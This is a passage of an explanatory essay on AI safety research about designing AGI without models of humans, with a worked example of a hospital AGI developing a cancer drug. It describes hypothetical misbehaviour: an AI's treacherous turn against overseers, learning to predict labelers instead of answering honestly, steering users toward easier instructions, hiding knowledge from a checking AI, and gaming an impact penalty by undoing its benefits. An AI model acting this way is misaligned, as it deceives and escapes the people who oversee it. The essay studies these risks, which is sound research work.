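Finally, the best way to plan transit may be to think somewhat as people do. Experienced planners know how to divide a city's problem into lines and stations, and when a neat solution on one line will cause trouble on another. The AGI's builders might want to copy those skills, but judging whether a compromise is reasonable depends partly on knowing what residents will put up with, so copying the skill would probably copy some of that knowledge too.

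### How much information is missing

Shah thought these costs were larger than the essay suggested. In comments on it, he imagined the very large set of things that an AI could do, from which its builders want to pick out the few they would like. Each bit of information they supply cuts the set in half. If $N$ transit designs are possible and $M$ of them are good, the builders need about

$$\log_2 \frac{N}{M}$$

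bits. Suppose there are $2^{30}$ possible designs, or about a billion, and $2^{10}$ good ones, or about a thousand. The builders then need 20 bits. They might supply 12 of these with rules about cost, capacity and the steepness of the track, leaving $2^{18}$ designs. If none of the good designs breaks the rules, one in 256 of the remaining designs is good.

The 8 missing bits concern what people want. Shah argues that a system with them would understand people well enough to cause the problems the essay describes. There is a limit to how useful a system can be without them.

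Operators could supply the missing bits themselves by inspecting designs until they found a good one. They would need to look at about 256 designs for each good one, and they would make mistakes. This weakens the main advantage of leaving out human models, which is that bad designs are less likely to look good. The table adds such a system to the earlier invented comparison, still with inspectors who approve 90% of the good designs:

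| System | Designs that are good | Bad designs that look good | Chance that a good-looking design is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models what pleases inspectors | 10% | 60% | 14% |
| No human model, equally good at design | 10% | 5% | 67% |
| No human model, missing 8 bits | 0.4% | 5% | 7% |

With these numbers, the system without a human model gives inspectors more reason for trust only if at least 0.9% of its designs are good. It can meet that threshold while being about eleven times worse at the job than the system with a human model, but not twenty-five times worse. A brain scanner is a more favorable case than a transit system because a test on a tissue sample can supply most of the missing bits without asking anyone's opinion.

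Kumar and Garrabrant mention several lines of research that don't rely on human models, including sealed environments and measures of a system's side effects. Shah replied that this research seems not to need human models only because it deals with safety and leaves usefulness aside. A preference for small side effects supplies only a few bits of information, and he worried that making it strong enough to prevent every catastrophe might stop the system from ever doing anything. Kumar and Garrabrant themselves say that side-effect measures make most sense for systems that act directly in the world, which will probably need to model people anyway.

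Shah could imagine two situations in which a group might accept the loss of usefulness. Countries could coordinate strongly enough to prevent anyone from building the more useful systems. Or one group could suddenly get far ahead and use its AGI for a pivotal act, then decide at leisure what else to build. In the second case, the AGI would have to help the group take control without considering how society would react to its actions. People would have to devise the plan and use the AGI for some narrow power, such as a new technology. Shah thought this would be particularly difficult, though he admitted he was relying on intuition. The plan to upload fifty researchers works this way, since people do the political thinking and the AGI only designs the scanner.

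### Garrabrant's three claims

Garrabrant and Shah, who was by then at DeepMind, discussed human models publicly in February 2021. Garrabrant complained that most plans for safe AI resembled one of two approaches, and that both tend to put human models into the system. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell and his colleagues proposed in 2016, the AI starts out unsure of its goal and learns it from a person who knows it. In Christiano's iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA, developers train a new AI to match what a person can achieve with the help of AI assistants, then use the new AI as the assistant in the next round. Garrabrant thought it plausible that concentrating on these approaches was a mistake.

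Garrabrant hoped for an AGI that does science and engineering. For this to work, builders must be able to make such a system without human models, it must be safer than one with them, and it must be enough to save the world. He gave a moderate probability that it would be much easier to align, and a small but not negligible probability that it would be enough. He thought the combination was still likely enough to deserve a lot of attention.

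Shah was somewhat more doubtful of all three. He agreed that builders can sometimes leave people out, as with AlphaFold, but he would probably bet against an AI learning to reason well about science in general without them. People already know how to reason this way, and an AI that can't learn from them might have to go through something like evolution to discover it. Garrabrant replied that builders could build in general ideas about good decision-making without copying anybody. He wasn't sure that how people actually make decisions would teach an AI much more.

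Audience members tried to work out what such training would look like. A program can become superhuman at Go by playing against itself, because the rules fully determine who has won. One listener pointed out that this method suits problems that a computer could solve by checking every possibility if it had unlimited time. Other such problems might include solving differential equations and extracting the most information from a given lump of biological material, which is close to what a brain scanner does. Garrabrant said he didn't know how to get from problems like these to a reliable scanner.

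Steve Byrnes, another alignment researcher, doubted that an AI unable to deal with people could compete with other systems or help much with alignment. Garrabrant answered with an imaginary world in which anyone who solves a certain mathematical puzzle gains unlimited computing power. An AI that knew only computer science could solve the puzzle, and people could use the computing power to do the rest. Whether narrow technical skill is enough therefore depends on which technologies are possible. Nobody at the discussion knew of a real technology that would clearly serve the same purpose.

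Another listener thought that someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800 could have gained great influence over the world. Shah found it hard to see how, unless that person already led a major power. Joe Collman, also in the audience, objected that taking control would be the easier part, because the danger from later AIs would remain. Hubinger argued that a purely technical AI can't do alignment work, so it wouldn't remove that danger directly.

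Shah said he was only a little more pessimistic than Garrabrant about the three claims, but they disagreed much more about the alternative. Shah thought developers had a good chance of making AI safer with close human oversight, perhaps enough to cut the risk in half. He thought a plan based on IDA was more than a hundred times more likely to work than one that avoids human models. Garrabrant wasn't satisfied with any plan, so he wanted people to keep studying both approaches. He and Shah attributed much of this disagreement to their different expectations about how well people will be able to see what an AI is doing and correct it.

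Garrabrant and Shah also disagreed about what would have happened if nobody had worried about AI safety. Garrabrant thought that developers would simply have trained AIs to solve problems, and that safety researchers had pushed the field toward human models. Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a goal. Garrabrant accepted this. If Shah is right, a group that wants to avoid human models has to give up a convenient training method as well as a safety method.

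### Feedback on how an answer was reached

Shah began the discussion by arguing that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its job and very little on where its training feedback comes from. A sales system has to understand customers whatever training method its developers use, but a physics system doesn't, so developers could train one through IDA, with people involved throughout, and it would still know little about people. If true, this claim would have made human models much easier to avoid.

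Garrabrant pointed out that the people in IDA both contribute their knowledge of physics and oversee the assistants. Oversight draws on much more of what makes them human. An AI might learn to solve differential equations from a person who can't write the method down as a program, and pick up little else. But if the person also judges whether the AI's approach is sensible or suspicious, the AI can learn about their judgment too.

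Shah then restated the point in a way Garrabrant found stronger than his own. Feedback on results can be almost independent of people, but feedback on the process that led to them probably can't, unless there is a correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on being human. Shah later said he hadn't appreciated this at the start of the discussion.

For example, an automatic test might find that the scanner made three errors per million cells. Somebody chose the test, but the error count depends only on the scanner and the tissue. Process feedback would require a reviewer to read the AGI's intermediate steps and mark those that look confused, irrelevant or dangerous. Each mark depends on what the reviewer knows, notices and worries about. An AGI that has learned to predict 50,000 of these marks has also learned something about the reviewer, perhaps including which kinds of mistakes they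 tend to miss.

Shah guessed that process feedback might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, a number he said he had made up. For a sales or marketing system, which already has so much, the increase might be 1%. The drawback is therefore greatest in the jobs where builders had the best chance of avoiding human models. Garrabrant thought that process feedback might bring even a marketing system somewhat closer to manipulating people, although it would hardly add to the system's information about them.

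Neither of them wanted to do without process feedback. An AI trained only on results can reach them by any process, and its developers may not know what it is. Developers could use IDA without process feedback, but Shah thought this would defeat much of its purpose. The same goes for AI safety via debate, a method in which two AIs argue and a person judges. With feedback only on who won, Shah said, debate becomes an ordinary two-player game, like the ones AlphaZero learned.

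Builders therefore have to choose between two different dangers. If they leave out process feedback, they may need an enormous blind search to find a system that can reason, and its way of thinking may be alien to them. If they use process feedback, the system may learn so much about people that overseers can no longer treat the presence of a model of a person as a sign that something is wrong. Garrabrant first suggested that the second danger might be greater, but he withdrew this and said only that the two were different enough that researchers should try to reduce both.

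One possible solution is to have a program check the process. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that researchers might be able to adapt methods like IDA and debate by replacing the human feedback with an independent algorithm. Lean already does something like this for mathematical proofs, but it only checks that each step is valid. It can't detect whether a valid step in an engineering calculation also serves a purpose the operators would object to.

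Garrabrant hoped for a version of IDA in which the people follow very strict procedures. He thought the best version should work almost as well if well-intentioned aliens took their place, because it needs only skill at dividing up problems. For a physics problem, the people's values would come in through the orders they give the finished system. Donald Hobson, an audience member, replied that people would still accidentally reveal things about themselves, even while solving equations. Garrabrant agreed in theory but thought the builders might get something very useful before these leaks caused trouble.

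Overseers could also watch the AGI's process without training it on what they see. If they only stop the system when it starts to model a person, ten stops followed by design changes reveal far less about the overseers than 50,000 marks do. They would still get the warning, but they would lose the main benefit of process feedback, which is that it can gradually teach a system to reason in ways they understand.

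### Ignorance as a temporary protection

Shah accepted that a system without human models would probably be safer when it was only somewhat smarter than people. Researchers especially fear a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong goals cooperates only until it is strong enough to win. This would be hard for an AI that didn't understand the people it had to deceive.

He was much more afraid of such a system if its intelligence could increase without limit. A system with goals may well seek more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn about them very quickly and then turn against them. Developers who had used IDA could at least hope that they had taught their system to really try to help.

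Garrabrant replied that he didn't want anyone to rely on ignorance forever. He said that the future must eventually be shaped by human values, and that his approach only postpones this. In an example he called a silly plan, an AGI could turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent brain scanning. People could then run HCH, Christiano's name for a process in which a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of themselves, each of whom can consult more copies. IDA tries to approximate HCH with trained AIs, but Garrabrant thought HCH itself would be much safer. Shah had no objection to postponing the problem.

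This reply works only if the AGI can do its job before it becomes capable enough to overcome its ignorance. The least-capability rule faces a similar difficulty, since a system may become dangerous before it becomes useful enough. Turning Jupiter into a computer presumably takes more intelligence than designing a scanner on Earth. It might take far more than Shah considered fairly safe, and neither man had a good way to estimate how much it would take.

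Even a moderately intelligent AI that knows nothing about humans could still reason about agents in general. A listener suggested that it might attack whoever was running its sealed environment without knowing what they were. Shah and Garrabrant both thought that builders who take this approach should probably also exclude reasoning about agents. But Garrabrant didn't know whether a system could do anything very powerful without such reasoning, and he said that a lot of plans would be doomed if it couldn't.

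Christiano commented on Arbital that a system which goes wrong only when it thinks about people must have a deeper fault, and he assumed that MIRI would agree. His point applies to Shah's scenario, where the system has an unsafe goal before it learns about anyone. Not knowing about people keeps the system from doing much damage but doesn't correct the goal, and may also keep the builders from noticing it.

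He also thought that the behaviorist genie would matter only under two unlikely conditions. Every reasonable approach to controlling AI would have to fail, and either a very well-coordinated group would have to take over the world or the world would have to become very well coordinated. Shah's two situations nearly match the second condition. Arbital partly concedes the point about usefulness, calling the limit on modeling minds "a very severe restriction". The limit would block several obvious ways to work out what people value, even when an order to the genie depends on those values, and other kinds of genie may be easier to build.

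Builders who have done their best to get a system's goals right can still keep it ignorant of human minds as a second protection. If they then find that the system has been modeling people and planning around them anyway, they should follow Christiano's advice and treat this as evidence about the whole design, because stopping only the modeling would leave the deeper fault in place.

### Hiding people from a system during training

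Christiano considered a more limited way to keep an AI ignorant of humans in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). He was trying to train AIs to answer questions honestly. Suppose technicians label thousands of scans as "damaged" or "undamaged", and developers train the AGI to give the same labels. The AGI might learn to report whether the tissue is damaged, or it might learn to predict what a technician would say, which Christiano calls the instrumental policy. The two policies give the same answer until the tissue has damage that no technician can see.

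Training may favor a system that predicts the technicians' judgments over one that reports the truth, because the predictor scores better when the technicians make mistakes. Prediction is also easy for a system that already has a good model of technicians. Honest reporting may take more work, because the AGI has to translate its own representation of tissue into the technicians' terms.

If the AGI had no information about people or about how its training worked, it would have no model to reuse, and honest answers might be easier to learn. Christiano thought that complete ignorance would remove the danger entirely, but that some information would inevitably leak in. Anything that people have made reveals something about how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. An AGI that learned a little in this way might mix honest reporting with prediction. Christiano thought a moderate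 leak might be harmless, but he would be quite uncomfortable relying on that.

Hiding information doesn't help if the system works out how people see the world from the training questions. In the scanner example, the AGI might learn from the labels alone what the technicians can see and what they count as damage. The developers can't hide the labels, because the AGI needs them to learn the task.

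Christiano's more general worry was that avoiding human models relies on "security through obscurity", a term from computer security for protection that fails once an attacker learns how the system works. The approach depends on hiding a fixed set of facts about people from an AI that keeps getting better at working things out. Christiano had sometimes hoped to make training too complicated for an AI to predict, but he would have done this by adding other AI systems to the process, whose complexity could grow along with the AI's abilities. He compared this to keeping a cryptographic key secret rather than the encryption method.

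He concluded that hiding information probably wasn't a good solution, and he strongly preferred methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people. But hiding information did get around his particular arguments for why honest answers would be hard to train, so he thought he might return to it if other approaches failed.

One reader of Christiano's post suggested looking for designs that forget a given fact however often someone tells them. A further reply raised a problem with training an AI against a second one that tries to extract the forbidden information. The builders can measure success only if the second AI doesn't already know the answer. With a secret number, they can train the first AI many times on different numbers and see whether the second can tell which was used. But they can't repeat the training in many worlds where human beings are different. They could instead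 train the second AI to answer questions about people, but it might then learn the facts for itself instead of extracting them from the first. If they limit how much it can learn, the first AI may be able to hide its knowledge in a form too complicated for the second to read.

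## The three rules applied together to one task

The three rules are harder to apply to a cancer treatment than to a brain scanner. Much of the work is chemistry, but the result affects patients and doctors, who don't all want the same thing from it.

In this invented example, a research hospital owns a task-directed AGI that follows all three design rules strictly. The operators order it to develop a treatment for one type of pancreatic cancer without harming patients. Arbital's *Safe plan identification and verification* describes what is needed to carry out such an order safely. The AGI must recognize outcomes in which it has done the task and find a plan that reaches one of them without bad side effects. The user must then be able to confirm that the plan is acceptable.

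### Understanding the order

The rule against human models applies as soon as the AGI receives the order. A human chemist who hears "without harming patients" knows that nausea may be acceptable and liver failure isn't. The AGI can't work this out from a detailed model of what people want. Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* ranks systems by how well they understand their users:

| Level | What the AGI does with the order | What it has to know about people |
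|---|---|---|
| No understanding of intentions | May propose a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, which the user has to veto | Nothing |
| Do What You Don't Know I Dislike | Plans to seal any blood vessels that the surgery cuts | Which things in the world people care about |
| Do What You Know I Understood | Reports where the users expect something different from what it expects | What the users believe |
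| Do What I Know I Mean | Guesses that the user wants the patient to be healthier for the patient's own sake | How users behave and what they prefer |
| Do What I Don't Know I Mean | Warns the user that some further fact might change their mind | How the user would think with more knowledge |
| Extrapolated volition | Does what the user, or everyone, would have ordered if they were as smart as the AGI | How people's judgment would develop |

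The hospital's AGI can reach the level "Do What You Don't Know I Dislike" with a list of important organs, which isn't a model of anybody's thoughts. It probably can't go higher, because the next level would require it to keep track of what the doctors believe, which the rule against modeling human minds is meant to prevent.

The doctors therefore have to write down what they mean. They might require that half of the patients live at least two more years, and that no more than 1 in 100 suffer permanent organ damage. They have to choose these numbers without the AGI's help, on behalf of patients who would disagree about whether an extra year of life is worth constant pain.

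The AGI can ask questions, but it has to guess which differences matter. Suppose one drug that fits the order causes hair loss and another causes infertility. An AGI with no idea what people care about can't tell that it should ask about the side effects but not about the color of the pill.

Arbital suggests a possible repair, in which the AGI has a special model of some of its programmers' intentions that isn't good enough for manipulating them. At the hospital, this could be a list of 200 medical conditions, each with a severity score from the doctors. The AGI would ask a question whenever two acceptable plans had very different total scores, so it would ask about infertility but not about pill color. It would also miss any harm the doctors had left off the list, such as a permanent loss of taste. They could keep adding to the list, but if they add what patients fear and how particular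 doctors weigh risks, it will gradually become the kind of model that the rule forbids, and nobody has worked out where to stop.

Even a simple model gives the AGI some room to influence its users. Yudkowsky points out in *User manipulation* that an AI which takes instructions will by default expect to succeed more often when its instructions are easier. An AGI could reasonably ask, "May I count a smaller tumor as a success?", but a yes would make its job easier, because a tumor can shrink without the patient living any longer. The comparison of severity scores avoids this problem only if the AGI can't choose its questions by how much the answers would help it.

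A commenter named Eli sketched a planning system that keeps its human model in a separate part. Another part interprets requests like "cure cancer", a planner simulates the world, and an interface displays the plans and their outcomes. If the builders could keep knowledge of people out of the planner, overseers could still treat a human model there as a warning sign. But the whole system would break the rule against modeling human minds, and a bug or an impatient programmer could connect the planner to the human model.

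A good interpreter also creates what Arbital calls the Valley of Dangerous Complacency, where the system is nearly always right, so its users stop checking. If the project involves 10,000 judgments about what the doctors meant, an interpreter that is right 99% of the time will make about 100 mistakes, while one that is right 99.999999% of the time has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of making any. The doctors might find it hard to tell the two apart after a month of good results.

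### Searching for candidates

The least-capability and domain rules limit the search for a drug. The AGI may examine up to 100,000 molecules, using only what it knows about chemistry and pancreatic cells. It returns the first one that kills at least 95% of the cancer cells in a dish and spares at least 95% of the healthy ones. If it finds none, it reports failure and stops.

The AGI can't look for the best molecule or consider whether a drug is the right approach. A blood test that catches the cancer a year earlier might save more lives, but to come up with that idea the AGI would need to know about screening programs and how often people visit a doctor, which are outside its domain. Specialists have to choose the approach before the AGI starts, and the AGI can't tell them if they choose badly.

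The loss is otherwise smaller here than at any other stage. Chemists can check each result in a laboratory, and the work requires hardly any knowledge of people. Some molecules interfere with the dye that marks living cells, so they look effective without killing anything. A mild search would even be less likely to choose one of them than a harder search for the highest score. A quantilizer could work here too, if it sampled from the molecules that chemists would plausibly try.

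### Predicting side effects

A drug that works on pancreatic cells might damage the heart, react badly with blood thinners or harm a fetus. An AGI that knows only about pancreatic cells won't predict any of this. To predict these effects, it needs the operators to approve searches that cover physiology, genetics and other medicines, and each approval makes it less narrow. If they refuse, it will be worse at avoiding harm to patients, which they asked it to do.

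Some side effects also depend on what patients do. People skip doses, take two pills to make up for it, and don't always admit how much they drink. The AGI isn't allowed to model why, so a person has to give it a figure, such as 15% of patients missing a dose each week. The figure will be wrong if the new drug makes people feel so ill that they skip more doses than usual.

Perhaps the AGI could avoid side effects in general, without knowing which ones people mind. *low impact*, an encyclopedia entry on this idea, considers a penalty for how far a plan moves the world from what would have happened if the AGI had done nothing:

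$$\text{penalty}(\pi) = \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[d(o_\pi, o_0)\big].$$

Here $o_\pi$ is the outcome of plan $\pi$, $o_0$ is the outcome if the AGI does nothing, $d$ is some measure of the distance between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much the distance counts.

This penalty gives the AGI a reason to undo the good it does. If the treatment saves 10,000 people a year, the AGI can reduce the penalty by killing 10,000 others, which brings deaths back to what they would have been without the treatment. The operators would have to exempt the consequences they want or accept, such as patients noticing they feel better, the population rising and hospitals losing income. They can't exempt everything that follows from the cure, because that would also permit a cure that copies itself and consumes the biosphere. But separating the good consequences from the bad requires knowledge of human values, which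 the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

The penalty might still help the AGI choose what to ask. The AGI would rank the effects it expects by size and report all the large ones to the doctors, who would decide which to allow. This fits the rule against modeling human minds well, since people judge which effects matter. But size is a poor guide to importance. A fatal reaction in one patient out of 50,000 might come near the bottom of the list, with a fall in hospital income near the top.

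### Checkers that only answer yes or no

Yudkowsky's dath ilan list instead proposes giving safety questions to a separate checker. The part of the AGI that designs the drug would consider only a short period, such as the first 30 days of treatment. The checker would then answer yes or no to one question, "Would this drug cause serious harm within ten years?", and the designing part would not use the answer to improve its drug. The two parts would also use different algorithms, presumably so that one flaw wouldn't mislead both.

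A checker that forecasts ten years ahead needs a much broader model than the part that designs the drug. The model must cover the heart, the immune system and aging, and perhaps what patients do when they feel better. The hospital would then have a more capable system than the chemistry alone requires, which conflicts with the least-capability rule. Yudkowsky accepts this and allows checkers somewhat more power than the parts that produce plans, with good reason, since a system that can only output a single yes or no has little room to carry out a scheme of its own.

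How safe this is depends on what happens after the checker finds a problem. If the AGI automatically submits another molecule, the two parts together become a search for anything that the checker will pass. Suppose only 1 in 10,000 of the effective molecules is safe over ten years, and the checker passes all the safe ones and 1 in 1,000 of the harmful ones. Out of 10 million effective molecules, it will pass 1,000 that are safe and about 10,000 that are harmful, so about ten out of every eleven molecules it passes will be harmful.

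To avoid this, the operators could have each warning stop the work until a person has looked at it. But the doctors will then want to know what the problem is, and the checker has only output a yes. They can ask whether the problem involves the heart, then whether it involves an irregular heartbeat, and so on. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish among about a million answers, so doctors who keep asking can get fairly detailed advice from a checker limited to one-word replies.

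### Explaining the plan

The doctors must understand a plan before they can approve it. According to Arbital, it is an open problem how an AGI could explain things to its programmers without searching for the explanation that scores best. If the hospital's AGI scored its explanations by how many doctors said they understood, it could get a high score by leaving out the complications.

Under the rule against human models, the AGI fills in a fixed form with the drug's target, the dose, the predicted survival times, the tests it has run, and every side effect above a certain frequency. It can't notice that a surgeon has misread the form, or find a better comparison for a board member who has never studied chemistry. A pharmacologist has to do both, and understand the plan well enough to explain it honestly.

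Under the dath ilan list, the AGI should also reason in concepts its operators could describe briefly, so that they can inspect the reasoning itself and rely less on the AGI's explanations of it. This would exclude some good treatments. A drug that works through 100 small effects on different proteins may have no short description, even if it is the best drug available.

An AGI at the "Do What You Know I Understood" level would warn the doctors when they were about to approve something they had misunderstood. Part of this is possible without a model of anyone's beliefs. Before seeing the AGI's forecast, the doctors could write down 50 measurements they expect from the first trial, and a simple program could list where their predictions differ from the forecast. If the doctors expect tumors to shrink within a month and the AGI's forecast has them growing first, the doctors will find out before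 the trial begins. This method only catches mistakes about what the doctors thought to write down.

### Carrying it out

A general AGI might manufacture the drug, recruit patients, write to the regulators and adjust each dose. Under the least-capability rule, people do most of these jobs, since the task doesn't require the AGI to do them. The rule against human models also makes the AGI bad at recruiting and negotiating.

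Yudkowsky wants operators to do a vital piece of thinking themselves whenever they can, provided they can understand the step and taking it over doesn't make the system too slow to be useful. Suppose a committee needs two days for each decision. Fifty decisions would take 100 days, which is short compared with a drug trial, but 5,000 would take more than 27 years.

Hubinger takes this approach furthest in a proposal called microscope AI. Developers would train a network to make predictions, use transparency tools to find out what it has learned, and leave all the decisions to people. He expects human involvement to take fairly little effort if people mainly want help with a small number of important decisions, but too much for large numbers of minor ones. Drug development mostly fits the first case, because doctors and regulators already decide whether a trial goes ahead, but adjusting the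 doses of 10,000 patients every hour would fall into the second.

The dath ilan list also includes an off-switch in every plan. This favors a pill that leaves the body in two days over engineered cells that multiply inside the patient. The cells might cure more people, and their designers could add a gene that lets doctors kill the cells, but the hospital would have to be sure the gene still worked after many generations.

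Off-switches don't help much if another machine takes over the work. *Low impact* describes a related problem that Stuart Armstrong noticed first. Two AGIs share a task, and each will finish it if the other stops. Each compares its plan with doing nothing, finds that the result would be almost the same, and concludes that it has almost no impact. A hospital that kept a spare copy of its AGI for emergencies could accidentally cancel the penalty on side effects.

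### Who would accept the loss?

The hospital's AGI fares differently on Hubinger's two kinds of competitiveness, training and performance. Part of the training seems practical, since leaving subjects out of the data took few extra resources in the filtering experiments on small models. But the hospital would also need a separate checker and a reliable detector for human models. Nobody knows what resources the detector would require, because nobody has built one.

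Whether the AGI performs well enough depends on the customer. The hospital wanted one drug, and the restricted AGI might well provide it. A drug company would probably pay more for a system that could also write to regulators and answer patients' questions. Hubinger thinks the prospects for narrow systems depend on whether truly general ones are feasible and economically necessary. He also rejects proposals that are safe only because they change nothing, and a restricted AGI that finishes long after its unrestricted rivals would change almost nothing.

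Suppose the restrictions delay the treatment by three years, and the cancer kills 20,000 people a year. Up to 60,000 people would then die because of the delay. With about eight billion people alive, an added 1 in 130,000 chance of an unrestricted AGI killing everyone would match that number in expected deaths. Many people who worry about AGI would put the added risk far higher, so they should accept the delay. The company making the choice has less reason to accept it, because it would lose three years of sales while nearly all the benefit of the lower risk would go to people who aren't its customers.

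This gap between private and public interests supports Christiano's objection on Arbital that such a loss would take exceptional coordination. The objection is weaker for a single job. A hospital can use a restricted AGI for chemistry while other companies sell general assistants, much as laboratories use specialized programs today. But the hospital's restraint does little to protect anyone from those assistants, and a group that wanted to make the whole world safer would have to persuade or stop its rivals.

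### Recent arguments for narrower AI

In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, calls on governments to close the "Gates" to AGI and superintelligence. He worries most about systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable at once. He thinks systems with two of these properties need great care, and those with only one, such as the Go program AlphaGo, are the least troubling.

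In the chapter *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that people can get nearly everything they want from "Tool AI", which stays under human control. Biologists and doctors would use it to speed up their own research. He admits that cures will take longer and calls this a real drawback. He replies that people can still build AGI later if they learn to do it safely, whereas they couldn't undo a disaster. Waiting would help people who are alive later, but not the patients who die in the meantime.

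Emilia Javorsky, a colleague of his with a medical degree, doubts that the loss is as large as people assume. In the Center for Humane Technology's *why superintelligence wont cure cancer*, she complains that people repeat the promise of a cure without examining it. If trials and approvals take most of the time, as they might in the hospital's case, a more intelligent system would save less of it.

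Aguirre's proposal overlaps with the first two design rules more than with the rule about minds. He lists personalized persuasion among the main threats from Tool AI, but he wants loyal assistants that put their users' interests first, and these would need to know their users fairly well. He would allow developers to combine limited components into a powerful system that people can monitor, although Drexler warned that combining safe specialists could be risky.

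He also says that developers of autonomous systems should quantify the probability of a failure and justify the number, ideally with a mathematical proof. Keep the Future Human acknowledges that such proofs now work only for quite short programs and simple properties. The claim "This system contains no detailed model of a doctor" isn't yet precise enough to prove.

Aguirre writes in the conclusion of *Keep the Future Human* that global limits would require international cooperation, "but less than one might think". The best support for this may be his claim that an AGI race only decides which country a superintelligence takes over first. The *Keep the Future Human* site presents his later essay, *Control Inversion*, as an argument that superintelligent agents would absorb power rather than grant it. A government that believed this would have little reason to cheat on an agreement, but one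 that expected to keep control of its AGI would have a strong reason to. No country has yet imposed the limits he asks for.

Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, made a similar case in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), which announced a new team to build very advanced AI for specific problems, with limits on its autonomy. He expects a series of specialized systems to be easier to align and contain than a single unlimited one. According to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. If it did, Microsoft would be an example of a company accepting the loss. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the same announcement as an attempt to catch up in the race to AGI.

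Suleyman's main example is medical. Microsoft's MAI-DxO reached 85% on published diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, where he says human doctors manage about 20% at best. The system has a narrow job but does it by coordinating general language models, whose knowledge extends well beyond medicine. He also wants to give everyone a personal AI companion that adapts to their life and pushes back when that is in their interest, a job that a behaviorist genie would do very badly.

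Suleyman acknowledges what he calls a collective action problem, because less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks companies and governments will have to coordinate to solve it, which is close to what the objection on Arbital predicts. NDTV Profit's *You Can't Steer Something You Can't Control* (2026) reports that he argued in January that containment has to come before alignment. By containment he means being able to set and enforce limits on what a system does. Outlook Business' *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year* (2026) reports that a month later he predicted AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. A set of narrow systems could conceivably do that, but it would need to cover law, accounting, marketing and project management.

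Microsoft's products so far look more like those of its competitors than like the hospital's AGI. At its 2026 developer conference, the company announced seven models for images, speech, coding and other uses, including its first reasoning model (TechRadar, *'We need an AI that places humanity first'*, 2026). Ali Farhadi, who was leading the superintelligence team by August, told Foley (*Microsoft 2.5*, 2026) about building the company's own frontier models and tuning them for specific industries. Tuning a general model for medicine makes it better at medicine, but doesn't remove what it learned in training about everything else, including the doctors who use it.
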